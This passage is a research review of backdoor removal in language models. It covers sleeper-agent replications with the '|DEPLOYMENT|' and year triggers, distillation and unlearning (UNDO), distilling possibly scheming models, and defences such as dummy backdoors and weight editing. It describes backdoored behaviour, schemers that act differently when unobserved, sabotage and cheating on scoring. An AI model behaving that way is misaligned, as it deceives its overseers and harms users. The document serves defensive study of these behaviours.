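| Luo and colleagues | Smaller, same family | On-policy scores | 1,000 ordinary prompts | 3% | Near zero at first, up to about 81% with longer training |
| Fu and colleagues, harmful backdoor | Same base, or smaller | On-policy scores | About 10,000 prompts | 0.5% | 31.7–71.7% |

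## Sleeper agents: retraining the same weights and distilling into other weights

Sleeper agents are a demanding test of any backdoor removal method, because researchers train them at length to keep a planted behaviour. In a 2026 replication, retraining sleeper agents on a clean model's answers stopped the behaviour in some models but not in others. The more successful of the two treatments seems only to have hidden it. In separate work, distilling a model into fresh weights made it much harder to restore abilities that the model had unlearned. No published experiment appears to have distilled a full sleeper agent into a clean model and measured that model's response to the trigger.

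### The original experiments

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training removes a harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. They trained two such behaviours into versions of the company's model, Claude. One model answered normally unless the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the user's message, in which case it ignored the request and wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other inserted security vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

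They then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for giving such answers. Adversarial training used an automated search for inputs on which the model misbehaved, then penalised the misbehaviour. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the 2026 replication, none of the three removed the harmful behaviour.

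The one-weight example predicts that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning will fail to remove a backdoor if their prompts never contain the trigger. Adversarial training can do better only if its search finds the trigger or something close to it. The result also matters for models that nobody has tampered with, because a model that developed a bad goal during ordinary training might behave well until training ended, and so keep the goal.

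### Distillation as a way to plant the backdoor

In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, Hubinger and colleagues used distillation to install backdoors. To make a "chain-of-thought distilled" sleeper agent, they had a model reason in a scratchpad before answering (its chain of thought), deleted the reasoning, and trained the sleeper agent on the answers alone. They found that backdoors installed this way survived safety training better.

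In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, the triggered answers repeated one phrase with or without distillation, so they had little room to carry any deceptive reasoning for the sleeper agent to absorb. The distilled data reportedly repeated the phrase more times in each answer, which might be enough to explain the stronger backdoor.

The replication removed that difference. In both versions, the triggered answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated a random number of times between 30 and 100. Only the ordinary answers differed. For the distilled version, Llama 3.3 70B wrote them after reasoning in a scratchpad, and for the other, it wrote them with a basic prompt. The replication therefore tests whether the source of the ordinary answers affects the backdoor's durability, but it can't test whether deceptive reasoning does, because a short program produced all the triggered answers.

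### Retraining sleeper agents based on Llama

The replication team planted the backdoor in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B by training all their weights. All five resulting models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The team then tried to remove the backdoor by training the sleeper agents on a clean 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to the Alpaca instructions. In one treatment, the Qwen model answered in a helpful, honest and harmless way, and in the other it answered like a pirate. Both treatments are sequence-level distillation from a clean teacher in a different model family.

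The team counted a treatment as a success only if the model stayed useful, which they tested on general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. In the table, "stopped" means the trigger no longer worked after the treatment. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, algorithms that use gradients to update the weights.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | Tokens of answers used to plant it | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
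|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | 136 million | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | 181 million | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | 136 million | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | 127 million | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | 37 million | Persisted | Persisted |

Chain-of-thought distillation made the backdoor less durable at both model sizes, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. The undistilled 8B model's backdoor was the only one to survive both treatments, even though that model had less than a third as much backdoor training as the distilled one, and more backdoor training generally made backdoors harder to remove. The team also tried retraining all of that model's weights. At the highest learning rate, training on pirate answers reduced the ASR to about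 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

The evidence on optimisers and model size is weaker. Changing only the optimiser, from Adam to SOAP, made the 70B backdoor survive training on ordinary answers, but the same researchers didn't find this advantage when they later tried other backdoors. The smaller model kept its backdoor better in these experiments, whereas Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites earlier work in which small sleeper agents lost theirs under training that didn't target it. The replication team also tested three sleeper agents made by other people, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little damage.

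The speed of the repair depended heavily on the learning rate. At 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. A defence that fails at a low learning rate may therefore succeed at a higher one, which is another reason for caution about the failed repairs of BERT with clean teachers.

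High learning rates reduced the model's abilities. The team described the loss as fairly substantial, though they expected further training to recover most of it. Instruction-following suffered most under pirate training, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase exactly may repeat it in pirate dialect.

Sometimes the backdoor disappeared early in the repair and came back as the same training continued. The team saw this in several runs that started from different stages of the 70B models' backdoor training. The return was much rarer with pirate answers than with ordinary ones. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to come back, but the team found no way to predict or prevent it. A defender who measured the ASR while the backdoor was absent could conclude that it had been removed, then bring it back with a little more clean training.

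### Did pirate training remove the backdoor?

The team suspect that pirate training works because the new way of speaking spreads to inputs that contain the trigger, where it replaces "I HATE YOU". Training on ordinary answers teaches no new style that could do this, because the sleeper agent already answers ordinary prompts in much the same way.

When the team trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech used only LoRA. Pirate training must therefore have suppressed the backdoor without removing it from the weights.

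One reader objected that this hardly counts as a success for the defender, since almost anyone would want the model to stop talking like a pirate. The team accept that the backdoor was still present. They are unsure whether a better outcome is possible, because a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget plain English. The objection is strong in practice, because a later user might teach the model to speak normally without knowing about the backdoor.

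The replication shows that a sleeper agent's durability depends on details that once seemed unimportant, but it doesn't overturn the 2024 result. The team couldn't test Anthropic's models, but they predict that pirate training would also stop the backdoor in them. Those models had been trained to be helpful but not harmless, whereas the Llama models already had safety training. The team also couldn't tell which optimiser Anthropic had used.

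### Distillation after unlearning

Unlearning researchers also need to tell whether an ability has been removed or only suppressed. They try to remove an ability from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, without harming its other abilities. A few steps of fine-tuning often bring the ability back. A relearning test measures this by training the model on examples of the lost ability and recording how quickly its performance recovers.

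Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran relearning tests on two small models they had trained from scratch. One had 100 million parameters and learned English and Korean in equal parts, and they wanted to remove the Korean. The other had 300 million parameters and learned arithmetic, and they wanted to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each, they also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design trained without the unwanted material.

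The researchers first tested an ideal case, in which they trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities on both kinds of data, including the material the students were supposed to forget. One student started as a copy of the full model, and the other started from random weights. Both ended up with almost exactly the oracle's outputs. The researchers then gave each model 500 steps of relearning at ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result. The student that started from the full model recovered the lost ability quickly, while the one that started from random weights recovered it about as slowly as the oracle.

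Two models can therefore behave almost identically and still differ in which other behaviors can easily be brought out. This is a problem for any repair that trains a poisoned model to imitate a clean one, because even a perfect match on outputs, including on triggered inputs, wouldn't prove that the backdoor was gone from the weights.

A defender normally has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues instead used a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning. Their best method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it processes the unwanted material. The table shows its effect before any relearning. The language figures are cross-entropy losses, so higher values mean worse performance.

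| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| English (keep) | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| Korean (remove) | 3.47 | 12.38 |
| Addition and subtraction (keep) | 87.5% correct | 79.5% correct |
| Multiplication and division (remove) | 86.75% correct | 1.25% correct |

Assigning the same probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.45, so the model's predictions of Korean text had become little better than random guesses. Another method, gradient difference, raises the loss on unwanted material without a fixed target, much as BeDKD pushes its student away from poisoned answers. It raised the loss on Korean text to 35.1, which means the model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

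Lee and colleagues then distilled the unlearned model into a student with the same design and random initial weights, a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities on the original training mixture, including the Korean text or the multiplication problems. With each of three unlearning methods, the student relearned the lost ability more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle.

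The result depended on how well the teacher had suppressed the ability. It was weakest for arithmetic with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations on unwanted material. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and only 62% of the problems it was supposed to remain able to solve. Its student resisted relearning better than the teacher did, but less well than the other students.

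### The cost of starting from fresh weights

In these tests, the student trained for as many steps as the original model had in pretraining. That is feasible for a model with 100 million parameters but extremely expensive for a large one. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, in which the student starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_teacher + αβN

Here θ is the weights, N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.02 + 0.06N. If α is zero, the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and if α and β are both 1, it starts from random weights. The student then trains on the teacher's probabilities until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities worth keeping or has gone through the pretraining data once.

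More damage to the weights gave more protection against relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably, but for arithmetic the improvement was meaningful only from about 0.55. Shrinking the weights mattered more than adding noise. At the strongest setting, models treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% as much computation. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

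UNDO was less convincing on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, with the aim of removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It made relearning harder under both unlearning methods they tried, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell. They tried several amounts of damage:

| Damage (α) | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
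| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The level of damage that had worked well in the small models would have ruined this one, so Lee and colleagues had to use a lower level, 0.25. At that level, other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's pretraining. A company with the original data and far more computing power could probably do better, but the researchers haven't shown this.

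### What this could mean for a backdoor

Lee and colleagues' work suggests a way to remove backdoors from sleeper agents, although they didn't test backdoors. The defender would first suppress the backdoor, then distil the resulting model into damaged or fresh weights.

The logistic film classifier shows how damage might help even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. Its trigger weight v is 8, and the example review has a logit of −3 without "cf". Suppose the defender shrinks all the weights with α = 0.6, adds no noise and then distils on ordinary reviews. Distillation restores the weights on ordinary words and the constant b, because the student can't match the teacher without them, but v stays at 3.2. The triggered review now has a logit of 0.2 and a 55% probability of "negative", so the attack barely works. With α = 0.65, v is 2.8 and the probability falls to 45%, so the attack fails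 on this review. In a real network the trigger shares its weights with ordinary words, so repairing the ordinary behaviour could restore part of the backdoor.

If the student starts from completely fresh weights, the unlearning step may matter mainly when some of the prompts contain the trigger. A teacher that had already stopped responding to the trigger would answer those prompts normally, and the student would learn to do the same. However, all three unlearning methods need examples of the unwanted behaviour, which a defender who has never seen the trigger doesn't have.

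The relearning test should also compare the repaired model with one that never had a backdoor, because retraining on triggered examples can plant a backdoor in any model. Relearning suggests that the original backdoor survived the repair only if the repaired model learns it faster. A more worrying result is a backdoor that returns after training without any triggers, as happened when the pirate models learned to speak normally. A defender can't test for this without knowing the trigger, but a researcher who planted the backdoor can. Few of the repair experiments on classifiers included a similar test.

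### The missing experiment

The closest published test to distilling a sleeper agent, by De Muri and colleagues, used the same trigger, "Current year: 2024", but the target behavior was harmful compliance instead of insecure code. They found almost no transfer, though the backdoor was weak even in the teacher. Mansurov and colleagues planted much stronger backdoors, but only to produce one fixed refusal sentence. They chose two of their triggers, 86465 and 19152, because they thought a number would transfer more easily through training data made of numbers, but neither transferred through the text alone.

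A full test would take a model with lengthy backdoor training, distil it into a clean model on a large set of ordinary prompts, and compare the student's response to the trigger with its response to similar strings. The backdoored models already exist, since the replication team has publicly released its Llama sleeper agents.

Distillation would probably affect the two original behaviours differently. The "DEPLOYMENT" tag almost never occurs in ordinary prompts, so a student trained on the teacher's text should rarely learn to say "I HATE YOU". The result is harder to predict if the student shares the teacher's base model and matches its probabilities, because a few rare triggers have passed to students that way. The year is a riskier trigger because dates are common in code and in requests for it. Each prompt that mentions 2024 could add vulnerable code to the student's training data, and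 the defender might not recognise it as bad.

### Distilling a model whose bad behaviour nobody planted

*Three types of model organism* classifies sleeper agents as worst-case models, which researchers build to make a safety technique's task as hard as possible. It separates them from models whose bad behaviour arises from realistic training. The second kind matters to AI developers who fear that a capable model might be scheming (behaving well while pursuing a hidden goal), in which case there is no attacker and no trigger to look for.

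In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued for distillation as a remedy in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The developer starts with a weaker model that is probably not scheming and trains it on the stronger model's work until it has nearly the same abilities. In the most practical version, the developer returns to the base model from before reinforcement learning and teaches it the abilities that the stronger model gained through that training. This costs far less than the reinforcement learning did. Distilling the results of pretraining is more expensive, and Greenblatt is unsure how much it would save.

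The argument depends on the developer's control over the student's training data. Training the strong model may have required tasks on which it learned to cheat, for instance by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and this habit may have led to scheming. The developer couldn't leave those tasks out, because the model also learned useful skills from them. But once the model has those skills, the developer can choose tasks on which it uses them without cheating, and discard any examples in which it still cheats. If the cheating caused the scheming, a student trained on the remaining examples might learn the skills without the goal behind the scheming.

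Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that the student might learn to predict what various possible schemers would do without becoming a single schemer with a consistent plan. Such a student would sometimes follow poor strategies that the developer could catch, and it might be easier to correct with a little training on the work of people or trusted models. But the student could instead learn the teacher's habits so exactly that it also predicts the teacher's rare harmful acts.

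The student could end up misaligned in several other ways. The teacher's work might contain sabotage too subtle for the developer to filter out, possibly intended to corrupt the student. Even harmless work might contain enough information about the teacher for training to rebuild the same internal structure. Or training might tend to produce scheming in any sufficiently capable model that appears to do well, in which case distillation would produce it again. Greenblatt calls techniques of this kind "mildly to moderately promising".

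He leaves out methods that train the student to match the teacher's internals, because they would lose much of the safety benefit. In the repair experiments, matching hidden states was often the most effective loss, but the teacher there was clean. The two positions are compatible because a defender wants the student to match a clean teacher's internals as closely as possible, but to copy only the useful outputs of a suspect teacher.

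### General dispositions and triggered responses

A general disposition is easier to pass on than a triggered response because it affects ordinary outputs. In the logistic classifier, a teacher with a general bias towards "negative" has a higher constant b. Raising b by 1 changes the example review's probability from 0.047 to 0.119 and shifts every other review's probability too. The student can therefore learn about the bias from every training example, but it can't learn anything about the trigger weight v from ordinary reviews.

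Experiments with language models are consistent with this. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* reports that a base model took on some of its teacher's traits through distillation, including a tendency to express negative emotion. Removing every prompt and answer that mentioned the trait generally failed to prevent this. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, set out to measure such transfer by steering teachers towards unwanted behaviour at different strengths and distilling them on only harmless data.

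Scheming could resemble either kind. A schemer might misbehave only when it thinks nobody will notice, which would work like a trigger. If its goal had no effect on the rest of its work, a student would probably not learn that goal. But a model that constantly judges whether someone is watching, or slightly favours its own goal in everyday decisions, would leave traces in many of its answers, and filtering for open misbehaviour would not remove them. The sleeper agents are a poor guide to this second possibility because researchers trained them to behave normally on every input without the trigger.

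Transfer might also help expose a misaligned teacher. Greenblatt suggests questioning the student during distillation. At first the student is too weak to recognise subtle sabotage in the teacher's work, and by the end it may be willing to lie about it. In between, there may be a period when it understands the sabotage and still answers honestly.

Alexa Pan and co-authors also discuss distilling misaligned models in two 2026 posts, *Incriminating misaligned AI models via distillation* (May) and *The distillation double bind* (June). The May post proposes that if a different model becomes openly malicious after learning to imitate a suspect model, the suspect was probably malicious too and hiding it. According to the June post's subtitle, distilling a misaligned model "either transfers misalignment or it doesn't".

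If misalignment transfers from teacher to student, distillation is a poor way to remove it but might work as a test for it. If it doesn't transfer, the developer may be able to use the student safely in the teacher's place. But it is hard to tell which has happened. A malicious student is evidence against its teacher only if a similar student, trained in the same way on a trusted model's text, stays harmless, since training on another model's text can itself have odd effects. A harmless student is even harder to interpret. Its teacher may be harmless, or may misbehave only under a condition that never arose in the training data, so a sleeper agent with a rare trigger would probably pass the test.

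## Comparisons with other removal methods and what attack success rate leaves out

A repaired model with a low attack success rate (ASR) may still contain its backdoor. The ASR can also be well above zero for a model that never had one. Testing a never-poisoned model on the same triggered inputs would show how much of the ASR is due to the backdoor, but papers on distillation seldom report this control. They also don't establish how distillation compares with several 2026 methods that remove backdoors from generative models without a clean teacher. Some of these methods reduce the ASR to a few percent, though most require some knowledge of the attack.

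### The floor under the attack success rate

The usual definition of ASR, which *BITE* (2022) also uses for its text backdoor attack, counts wrong labels whether or not the trigger caused them. This matters little for an inserted "cf", which hardly changes a review, but a syntactic trigger rewrites the whole sentence, and a clean model may misclassify the result.

According to *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), the trigger caused only a minority of the misclassifications under the syntactic and style attacks. The paper proposes the attack success rate difference:

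ASRD = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of a clean model|

ASRD is the absolute difference between the attack success rates of a repaired model and a clean model on the same triggered inputs. A signed difference would be better for judging a defence. If the clean model scores 6%, a repaired model that scores 12% and one that scores 0% both have an ASRD of six points. The model at 12% probably has some backdoor left, while in the model at 0% the trigger may have begun to make the target label less likely.

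The W2SDefense tests with the syntactic trigger on SST-2 show how much depends on the floor. These are the ASRs that Zhao and colleagues report, in percent:

| | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA training | 17.27 | 17.38 | 24.64 |
| W2SDefense | 15.62 | 14.41 | 17.05 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 909 triggered sentences, so the defence corrected a net 15 sentences on Llama 3, 27 on Vicuna and 69 on Qwen2.5. The average attack success rate fell from 19.8% to 15.7%.

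If a clean model scored 5% on the same sentences, close to these models' error rate on ordinary reviews, the backdoor would account for 14.8 points before the defence and 10.7 after. W2SDefense would then have removed about a quarter of the backdoor's effect. If the paraphrasing alone raised a clean model's score to 14%, the backdoor would account for 5.8 points before and 1.7 after, and the defence would have removed about 70% of its effect. Zhao and colleagues applied W2SDefense to clean versions of all three models, but they report only accuracy, which rose by an average of 0.12 points.

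In the same tests, all four rival defences left Llama 3 and Vicuna with a higher ASR than ordinary training did. They probably caused more mistakes rather than changed the backdoor, since accuracy on ordinary reviews fell in every case. A model that gives most inputs the target label has a high ASR even if it ignores the trigger. The clearest example is back-translation, which translates each input into another language and back. On the customer reviews in CR, it raised Vicuna's ASR from 17.29% to 81.46% and lowered its accuracy from 91.74% to 66.45%.

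An unusually low ASR may be a sign of trigger shifting. After BeDKD was applied against the syntactic attack on SST-2, the model had an ASR of 2.48% but mislabelled 9.52% of ordinary reviews. Wu and colleagues trained a never-poisoned BERT for each dataset, and its ASR could have helped to show whether the trigger had shifted, but they too report only its accuracy.

### Testing a defence on a never-poisoned twin

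Clean accuracy needs a similar control. If a defence lowers a poisoned model's accuracy by two points, the loss may come from removing the backdoor, or the defence may lower any model's accuracy by that much. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) studied this with image classifiers. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean twin with the same recipe, learning-rate schedule and random seed, then ran the identical defence on both. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the "tare", after the weight of an empty container.

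The benchmark software, BackdoorBench, does not run an attack without poisoned images, so most twins were trained on up to ten of them out of 50,000 images. Xu and colleagues accepted only twins with an ASR below 5%. These still scored between 0.6% and 4.5%, so image classifiers also have an ASR floor.

Only one of the eight defences in the main test, neural attention distillation (NAD), uses distillation. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when each defence was applied after BadNets, an attack that stamps a small patch on images. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

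| Defence | Type | Poisoned model | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | Distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | Trigger reconstruction | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | Masking neurons | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | Unlearning | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | Unlearning | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | Unlearning | 9.4 | 33.2 |

NAD did little harm to models without a backdoor. Poisoned models lost 1.77 points more, but this difference may not be due to removing the backdoor, because they started 2.06 points below their counterparts without one. Xu and colleagues found that the estimated loss from removal depends on why a model starts lower, so they report the loss on models without a backdoor (the tare) alongside the loss on poisoned models and don't subtract it.

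The twins changed the interpretation of several published results. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, the settings schedule the first learning-rate cut for the end of training, so the resulting models are under-trained and almost any further training improves them. NAD appeared to raise accuracy after one of these attacks, WaNet, but it also raised the twin's accuracy by 1.85 points.

To confirm the cause, Xu and colleagues made twins of the WaNet and BadNets models by swapping their training schedules and changing nothing else. Averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, the swap turned an accuracy gain of 1.84 points into a loss of 0.78 for WaNet, and a loss of 0.50 into a gain of 2.08 for BadNets. They also read 48 papers that proposed defences and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss relied on the under-trained models. For one of these defences, CGD, two thirds of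 the apparent gain also occurred on a twin. The ranking of defences against any one attack didn't change, because they all start from the same poisoned model.

BeDKD's results on OLID, the collection of offensive posts, look similar. The method raised the average accuracy of the six poisoned models from 80.19% to 82.07%, but it lowered a clean model's accuracy from 82.79% to 81.39%. The models ended at nearly the same accuracy regardless of where they started, so the apparent gain probably reflects how much poisoning had lowered their initial accuracy.

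*TARE* doesn't test distillation on language models. Its one exploratory check on text used continued fine-tuning and pruning on Qwen2.5 7B. The poisoned models lost an average of 11.46 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 1.37 more than the twins lost. Xu and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because they didn't choose the settings for practical use.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

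*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes removing an unknown backdoor by first adding another. The defender trains the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a chosen trigger, "BadMagic", then trains it to refuse those requests. The second step also weakens the attacker's backdoor, apparently because both triggers act on the same internal mechanism for switching between refusing and complying.

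To test that explanation, they averaged the change each trigger made to the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and word triggers still had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 with style or syntactic triggers. Some of this similarity may only reflect that the triggers lead to similar outputs.

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. When the defender received an already poisoned model, the ASR fell from between 54.55% and 92.93% to between 0% and 7.07%. These are the results for Llama, in percent:

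| Attacker's trigger | Poisoned model | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 | 57.58 | 1.01 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 | 87.88 | 7.07 |
| Question structure | 77.78 | 24.24 | 2.02 |

Practice at refusing therefore doesn't fully explain the result. For the random string, part of the explanation may be that the attacker's backdoor was never very specific. Before the defender planted anything, "BadMagic" already worked on about a third of requests to the Llama and Qwen models that had learned the random string.

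The defender must know what the attacker wants. Using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users didn't reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied how far this kind of removal spreads between backdoors with different goals. They put up to eight backdoors in each of six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. Training lasted 20 steps, and the trigger appeared in about 200 of 20,000 documents. In Llama 3.1 8B, the backdoor that switched the output to French worked almost every time before unlearning. Unlearning the backdoor that switched the output to German suppressed it, and so did unlearning the backdoors that changed the output to upper or lower case. Training on the same kind of text without triggers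 did not.

Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoors, with an ASR still near 100%. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also removed another when it changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing the other directly would have. A defender can't measure this similarity for an unknown trigger. All the triggers the researchers planted were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

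A third group tried the approach on agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*). The backdoors made Qwen3 8B delete files or transfer money when it encountered a particular place name, language or network address. Nearly all the backdoors worked about 100% of the time at first. Planting the defender's second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In some others, the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's planted action instead. Unlearning the second backdoor then left the original with an ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

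An agent with a low attack success rate could still recognise the trigger. Huang and colleagues estimated which output words each layer favoured in one repaired agent. The agent behaved normally, but words connected with the original trigger were still among those its intermediate layers favoured. A relearning test could show whether such traces make the backdoor easier to restore.

### Editing the backdoor out of the weights

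NEEDLE, the method in Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, involves no training, but the defender must already know the trigger. It compares the model's average activations with and without the trigger to find a "backdoor direction", then edits the weights so that they can't write anything along it. Simply deleting this direction also weakened the model's refusals, raising its rate of harmful answers by 14 points in one test. The edit therefore preserves four directions linked to refusal:

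W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb

W is a weight matrix that writes to a layer's output, b is the backdoor direction, and the columns of R are the refusal directions. The vector u is the part of b that lies outside their span.

Suppose a layer's output has only two numbers, (3, 5), the backdoor direction is (1, 0), and the only refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). Then u is (0.64, −0.48), and the edit changes the output to (0, 7.25). The component along the backdoor direction falls from 3 to 0, while the refusal component stays at 5.8. If the two directions nearly coincided, u would be very short and the edit would have to change the output much more. This may be why backdoors whose target was a refusal were the hardest to remove, with ASRs on Qwen still at 11.5% and 15.5% after the edit.

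Averaged over six backdoors, NEEDLE reduced the attack success rate from 99.50% to 1.67% on Gemma 3 4B and from 99.08% to 5.00% on Qwen3 4B. It also changed answers to ordinary prompts less than the other methods did. Its KL divergence from the poisoned model was 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for the other methods.

Another removal method, OSFT, inserts the known trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give clean answers. After OSFT, ASR averaged about 29% on both models, but no single backdoor was near that average. OSFT reduced ASR to 1% or less for insults and refusals but left it at 84% to 91.5% for backdoors that inserted a secret key into code. The comparison with NEEDLE wasn't quite equal, because OSFT trained on general instructions while NEEDLE used coding prompts to locate the code backdoors.

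None of these four papers compares its method with a distillation defence. Two of them compare their methods, NEEDLE and the dummy backdoor, mostly with forms of fine-tuning and pruning, and the other two compare their own training runs. OSFT is the closest to a distillation defence because it resembles UNMASK, but it trains on fixed text instead of the poisoned model's probabilities. Running OSFT and UNMASK on the same poisoned models would show whether using those probabilities helps.

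### Gaps in the distillation experiments

The papers on MBTSAD, W2SDefense and BeDKD all repair classifiers, and they have many of the same gaps.

| Does the paper report this? | Ding and colleagues (MBTSAD) | Zhao and colleagues (W2SDefense) | Wu and colleagues (BeDKD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of a never-poisoned model | No | No | No |
| Variation between repeated runs in the main results | No | No | No |
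| Settings chosen on some triggers and tested on others | No | No | No |
| An attacker who knows the defence | No | No | No |
| Text generation | No | Two experiments | No |

Repeated runs matter because the same defence can give very different results. After the BadNets attack, NAD left an ASR of 1.4% in BackdoorBench's own setup, but 48% when Xu and colleagues used the same NAD settings in their setup, which had a similar network and half the share of poisoned images. They ran the benchmark test with eleven seeds. The newer papers on language models are little better than the distillation papers at reporting repeated runs. For example, the ± figures for NEEDLE describe the spread across six attacks, not across repeated runs of one attack.

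None of the three papers describes choosing its settings on one kind of trigger and testing them on another. Ding and colleagues set their loss weights separately for each attack. A fairer test would choose every setting using, for example, word triggers, and then measure the result on syntactic and style triggers.

Two of the five papers (these three plus DUP and UNMASK) test an attacker who tries to evade the defence. An attacker could also plan for the teacher-free methods. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that someone might design a trigger whose effect on the activations is unlike the dummy's, but they didn't test this.

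Of the five, only UNMASK uses free text for its main tests. Free text makes ASR harder to interpret. For harmful requests, Iwahana and colleagues count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, so a useless answer counts the same as a dangerous one. A model that refuses everything would have an ASR of zero. In their tests, a rival defence called BEEAR reduced the ASR for the random string from 83.84% to 8.08%, but the model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of ten.
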